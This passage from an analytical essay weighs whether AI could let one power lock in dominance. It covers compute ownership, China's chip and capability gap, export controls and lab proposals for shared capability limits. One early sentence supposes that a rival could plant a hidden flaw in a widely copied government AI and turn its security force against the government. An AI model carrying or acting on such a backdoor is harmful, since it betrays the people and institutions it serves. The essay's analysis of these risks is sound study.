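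Of these causes, rebellion is the one a government could do most to remove with AI, but rival powers could partly bring it back. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples who resented Aztec rule, and France helped the American colonies break away from Britain. A power today might arm a rival's dissidents. If the rival's government ran on AI, the power might try to corrupt the AI instead, and a single hidden flaw in a widely copied system could turn the whole security force against the government at once.

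### How much the past can say about a world with AI

One objection to all this evidence is that every past state relied on people who aged, disagreed and could refuse orders. If states fell for those reasons, their record is weak evidence about institutions that don't rely on such people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this argument using their four causes, and conclude that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. The same objection applies to cases that seem to favour lock-in, such as African governments keeping their borders, because they did so when no country could double its army in a month.

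History is still the only long record of how rival powers behave, and it is more relevant to a future with several powers than to a future with one. A dominant institution might escape all four causes of instability, but rivals would still face foreign pressure and, until technological maturity, disruptive inventions. Arguments that AI breaks with the past are therefore weakest for a world in which A, B and C all survive.

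Even taken at face value, the historical record does not rule out lock-in. If the chance of a lasting lock-in had been 6 percent in every century since 2700 BC, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none by now, so that rate cannot quite be ruled out. At the same rate, the chance of one in the next thousand years would be 46 percent. AI could push the true rate well above anything in the past, or continuing rivalry could keep it low. Counting the centuries without lock-in cannot show which is more likely. The reasons particular arrangements ended, such as the spread of British machinery or the slow elimination of China's smaller states, are better evidence.

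## Observation: who holds compute and capability now, and whether the gaps are growing

Britain's rivals took decades to copy its machinery, but the leading AI developers are months apart in capability. Researchers have tracked these gaps closely since about 2023, which is far too short a time to show whether a lead can last for centuries. The data are better evidence of who holds the chips now and how quickly followers catch up.

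### Who owns the chips and who uses them

AI chips vary greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and data centres were running perhaps 12 to 16 million of them.

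Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at that time, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

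The best estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the world's running chips if there were 16 million and 51 percent if there were 12 million.

OpenAI's figure is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and gets a similar result from the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wider because both labs share chips with their parent companies, which also use them to recommend posts or serve cloud customers.

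Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit what each customer spends on equipment.

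A list of powers based on who owns the chips would therefore include Amazon and Oracle but leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs. Anthropic rents a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX, which runs a competing AI lab.

The companies that own the compute are still buying more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned as much as $740 billion in combined capital spending, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

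### China's share and the export controls

Estimates by country are rougher. *Who Owns the Future?*, a popular summary from Visuals for Humans, puts about 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 15 percent in China. The United States has therefore passed Davidson's threshold of half the world total in chips, but not in output.

China's largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI judges when each building began operating by checking satellite images for finished roofs, parked cars and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave. It estimates power from the cooling equipment and compute from the efficiency of the chips that Huawei probably installed. The estimate doubled in August 2026, when Epoch AI judged that one more building had begun operating.

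Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028, when Epoch AI projects that it will hold 141,000 H100-equivalents.

China has a smaller disadvantage in electricity than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, though other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that building power plants could help China narrow the gap in AI. But the Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent,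 while OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1. At those rates, China would need roughly twice as much electricity for the same calculation.

American export controls are a large part of the reason China lags in computing power, because they limit its access to the best foreign chips and to the equipment for making its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese factories should be making much more of the fast memory that AI chips need by 2028. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold in the same period, so Huawei would then be limited by how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte rather than by a shortage of memory.

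A change in American policy could alter this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it an amount of computing power it could not produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times what Horinger holds, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

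In November 2026, the American government and AI companies moved simultaneously to stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, according to the commentator Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). This is a step towards the American-led bloc that Davidson imagines outgrowing the rest of the world, though the present controls are much narrower than such a bloc might need.

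### How far behind the followers are

The measured gaps between China's best models and the leading models are much smaller than the years we would expect if capability simply followed compute. Most comparisons concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released it in November. The lag grew by 29 days while no better open model appeared, so it depends partly on when one measures it.

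The gap is larger in cybersecurity, which matters more for a contest between states. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind in October 2026. In earlier tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

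Public tests may understate how far trailing models are behind, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones.

Companies also keep their newest models to themselves. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's charts in December included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was clearly ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

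The lag shows no clear trend. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

### Why three months can be a long time

As with Davidson's economies, a constant time lag gives the leader a growing advantage if progress speeds up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Before 2024 it roughly tripled each year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which means it doubled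 about every 7.6 months.

If a follower is *L* months behind and the length doubles every *D* months, the leader can handle tasks that are

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

times as long. The table applies this to three of the measured lags. The last column imagines a future in which AI progress has become much faster.

| Lag | Doubling every 7.6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
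| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 56 |
| 6.5 months (cybersecurity) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 91 |

The best public models in METR's tests can manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A model 93 days behind them would manage tasks of up to about 15 hours at the current pace of progress, compared with about 20 hours at the slower pace before 2024.

The calculation assumes that a lag on one set of tests carries over to another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead estimates both the lag and the growth rates from METR's data. It finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's newer figure suggests,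 open models would not catch up. The AI Security Institute also found a narrowing gap, while Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures show no steady narrowing.

Having AI that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long does not make a country 1.8 times as powerful. A small difference in ability could determine whether a cyberattack succeeds but have no effect on how fast a factory runs.

### What a lead in compute buys

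The gap in chips is large but the gap in capability is small, which suggests that capability depends on much more than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Horinger's chips have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> 8-bit operations per second. If they sustained a fifth of that, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days. A shortage of chips would therefore not stop a Chinese developer that knew how to train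 a model of this size.

Working out how to train a model takes many more chips than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a laboratory gives half its chips to research and each experiment needs 10,000 of them, OpenAI could run 87 experiments at once with its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while a laboratory with all of Horinger's chips could run four. A follower can make up for running fewer experiments by copying the leaders' results, which explains why American companies want to stop distillation and why the leaders keep their methods secret.

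AI companies have to divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. At Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, total compute accounted for 57 to 70 percent of spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Z.ai spent 58 percent of its budget on compute for research and training alone. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in total, so a Chinese company can devote a larger share of its budget to research compute and still buy far less of it.

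AI may also be speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, and proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even if training runs grow little.

Outside evidence is less direct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three of four measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have focused their training. That focus could explain the acceleration even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up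 a large share of compute, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Concentration or fragmentation

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20 percent and keep outgrowing the world at these rates hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

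They could not keep growing at that speed afterwards, because a company that already uses most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as chip production. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. It would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, and Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI dramatically accelerates the whole economy.

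Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the industry may become more fragmented. Governments that fear depending on the United States or China are paying for their own AI, and higher defence spending gives companies in Europe, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine new customers. If investors lost faith in the most expensive models, competition might shift to making and using cheap, adequate ones, where smaller countries have a better chance. Chatham House accepts that this is speculative.

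Both trends could occur at once. Dozens of countries might have thriving AI industries while a few companies controlled the best models and the chips to run them. Whether that world was multipolar would depend on how much advantage the best models gave. If a cheap model can run a ministry or guide a drone nearly as well, fragmentation protects the smaller powers. But if the leaders' models can do research that no others can, the smaller powers' industries may matter as little as their shares of compute suggest. The evidence for concentration is stronger for now because it is based on chips that companies have already bought, but it covers only about two years.

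### Which feedback loops are visible

The figures support the reinvestment loop better than the other loops in RAND's growth model. In this loop, better AI raises income, and income buys hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI and to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But investors also pay for this growth, and they could stop. So far, the loop has also helped a follower more than the leader. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its spending is growing only threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic.

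Better AI has clearly brought in more customers too. But the figures do not show how much those customers' use improves the next model, and without that improvement there is no feedback loop between technology and deployment.

Self-reinforcing research, which produced nearly all the extreme gaps in Sytsma's simulations, is the hardest feedback loop to observe. If it were already helping the leader more than the followers, the followers should be falling further behind, but public estimates conflict on whether they are. The best evidence would come from the models that companies use internally, and outsiders have seen little of those.

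Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model both ultimately concern countries' shares of world output, and none of the figures shows AI raising one country's share. Sytsma's estimates of how well denying hardware works do not apply to today's export controls, because the leader is now the one denying hardware to the follower.

### Attempts to agree on limits

Some of the leading companies have begun to discuss slowing down. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of its training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss, the logarithm of perplexity,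 of 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At around 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's losses and offering to work on shared measures. But each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan proposes placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which OpenAI's essays do not mention. Outside checks seem essential for the agreement to work like restraint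 in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows down because it can see what its rival is doing.

OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Publishing the losses also gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as Pachocki acknowledges in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both actions are signs of goodwill, but in Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory reduces the danger much less than a common rule does.

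Governments could limit training compute instead, but McCandlish's disclosure makes that harder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the AI 2040 plan would let developers share their algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many more clusters are large enough. A reply notes that McCandlish was referring to most Claude models, and the strongest may still need more. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of its earlier figure.

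International agreement has gone no further than general promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. If the four that did not sign the Paris Call also stayed out of this framework, it would not bind the two countries that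 host about nine tenths of the world's AI compute, or the company that owns the most.
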